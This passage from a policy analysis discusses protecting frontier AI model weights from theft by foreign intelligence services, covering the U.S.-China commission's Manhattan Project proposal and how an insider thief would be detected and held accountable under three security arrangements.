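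Aschenbrenner based that stronger claim mainly on the view of one unnamed security expert. The expert thought China could probably steal AGI weights even after an all-out private effort to protect them, if that were its top priority, and that only something close to a government project could bring the chance below 10 per cent. Aschenbrenner gave no method for the estimate and acknowledged that he could not properly judge what such security would require. He also thought that stealing GPT-4's weights would do little for China, so his case depended on much more capable models arriving soon. In August, Kannegieter (2024) argued that the assumptions behind this timetable needed more scrutiny.

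Claims that China had already broken into the developers are hard to check. Aschenbrenner quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who compared the developers' security to Swiss cheese and said he assumed China had completely penetrated them. Gladstone wrote in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) that all the frontier developers were "almost certainly" penetrated. Arnold, who repeated the Swiss cheese comparison in August 2025, thought Gladstone had had extraordinary inside access. That makes Gladstone's view worth taking seriously, but outsiders still can't test it.

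On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a government "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members voted for. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security.

The two specific steps in the commission's recommendation concern speed, although the original Manhattan Project was also highly secret. Congress would authorise and fund long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Defense Secretary would give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts an order ahead of others. Neither step covers the protection of weights or developers' offices. Gladstone nevertheless cited the recommendation in 2025 as part of growing calls for government to help secure AI research.

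In a separate recommendation on espionage, the commission asked Congress to stop investors based in China from holding board seats or getting inside information at companies in strategic technologies. That would block one way of learning a company's secrets but would not stop a spy on its staff. Together, these recommendations would have government pay for much of the race to AGI without making it responsible for protecting the result.

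Arnold proposed something between these positions in 2025. Government would leave low-risk models alone and treat only the most dangerous ones, and the methods for building them, as state secrets. Companies would keep developing the most dangerous models in data centres that government audits, and public money would help pay for security. He doubted that a full Manhattan Project was necessary.

### One insider under three arrangements

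The proposed arrangements differ in who would notice if an engineer working with a developer's weights tried to copy them for a foreign intelligence service, who could stop her, and who would be accountable if she succeeded.

Suppose an employee has been recruited to steal model weights. If the developer leads and government only advises, the developer has to notice her behaviour through its own monitoring or a colleague's report. An intelligence agency might learn of her recruitment abroad, but it would have to decide whether warning the developer was worth the risk to its source. The developer can suspend her access at once and call the FBI, which can investigate and arrest her.

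If the weights are stolen anyway, the developer is accountable to its investors and customers, and possibly to a court. Under a purely voluntary arrangement, it might never tell the government about the theft. Officials who withheld a warning would probably be accountable only to their own overseers, in secret. The people harmed by the stolen model might never learn that the developer or the officials had failed.

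Under binding standards with inspection, such as RAND's mandatory model, the developer still monitors its systems and cuts off the access of an employee who tries to steal the weights. But an inspector has checked beforehand that the monitoring works. A colleague who sees that managers have let it lapse can report them confidentially, with legal protection against retaliation. Once the developer discovers the attempted theft, it has 72 hours to tell the regulator, which can order repairs or halt training.

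A developer that neglected its duties could be fined. It is harder to decide what should happen to one that followed its approved plan and still lost the weights. RAND's examples of critical violations include compromised sensitive systems, so the theft itself might count as one, with fines starting at $10 million. But the regulator would normally fine a developer only if it then failed to make the required repairs, and repairs would not recover the stolen weights. The regulator would also have to explain to Congress why it had approved an inadequate plan. Congress could ensure that someone paid for the harm by making the developer liable whatever precautions it took. That would encourage the developer to do more than the plan required, but would also punish it for attacks that no company could have stopped.

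Under government-run security, federal officers vet engineers before they get access to the weights and monitor them afterwards. The officers can combine what they see with classified intelligence without having to pass a warning to a company, so they may catch a thief sooner. They can also remove an engineer without asking her manager. If the weights are classified, prosecutors may be able to bring charges that they could not bring against Linwei Ding, the Google engineer whose espionage convictions a judge threw out.

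Under federal control, government would answer for a security failure, at least in principle. But it might investigate itself behind closed doors, and the developer could find it hard to recover its losses. Federal control also would not guarantee catching a spy on the inside, since strict federal vetting missed both Ana Montes and Robert Hanssen.

In all three arrangements, the first person to sense that something is wrong with an employee's conduct may be a coworker. A coworker who would tell a company security officer might hesitate if the report went straight to a federal investigator. Whoever runs security would have to make it easy to raise a small worry without accusing anyone of a crime.
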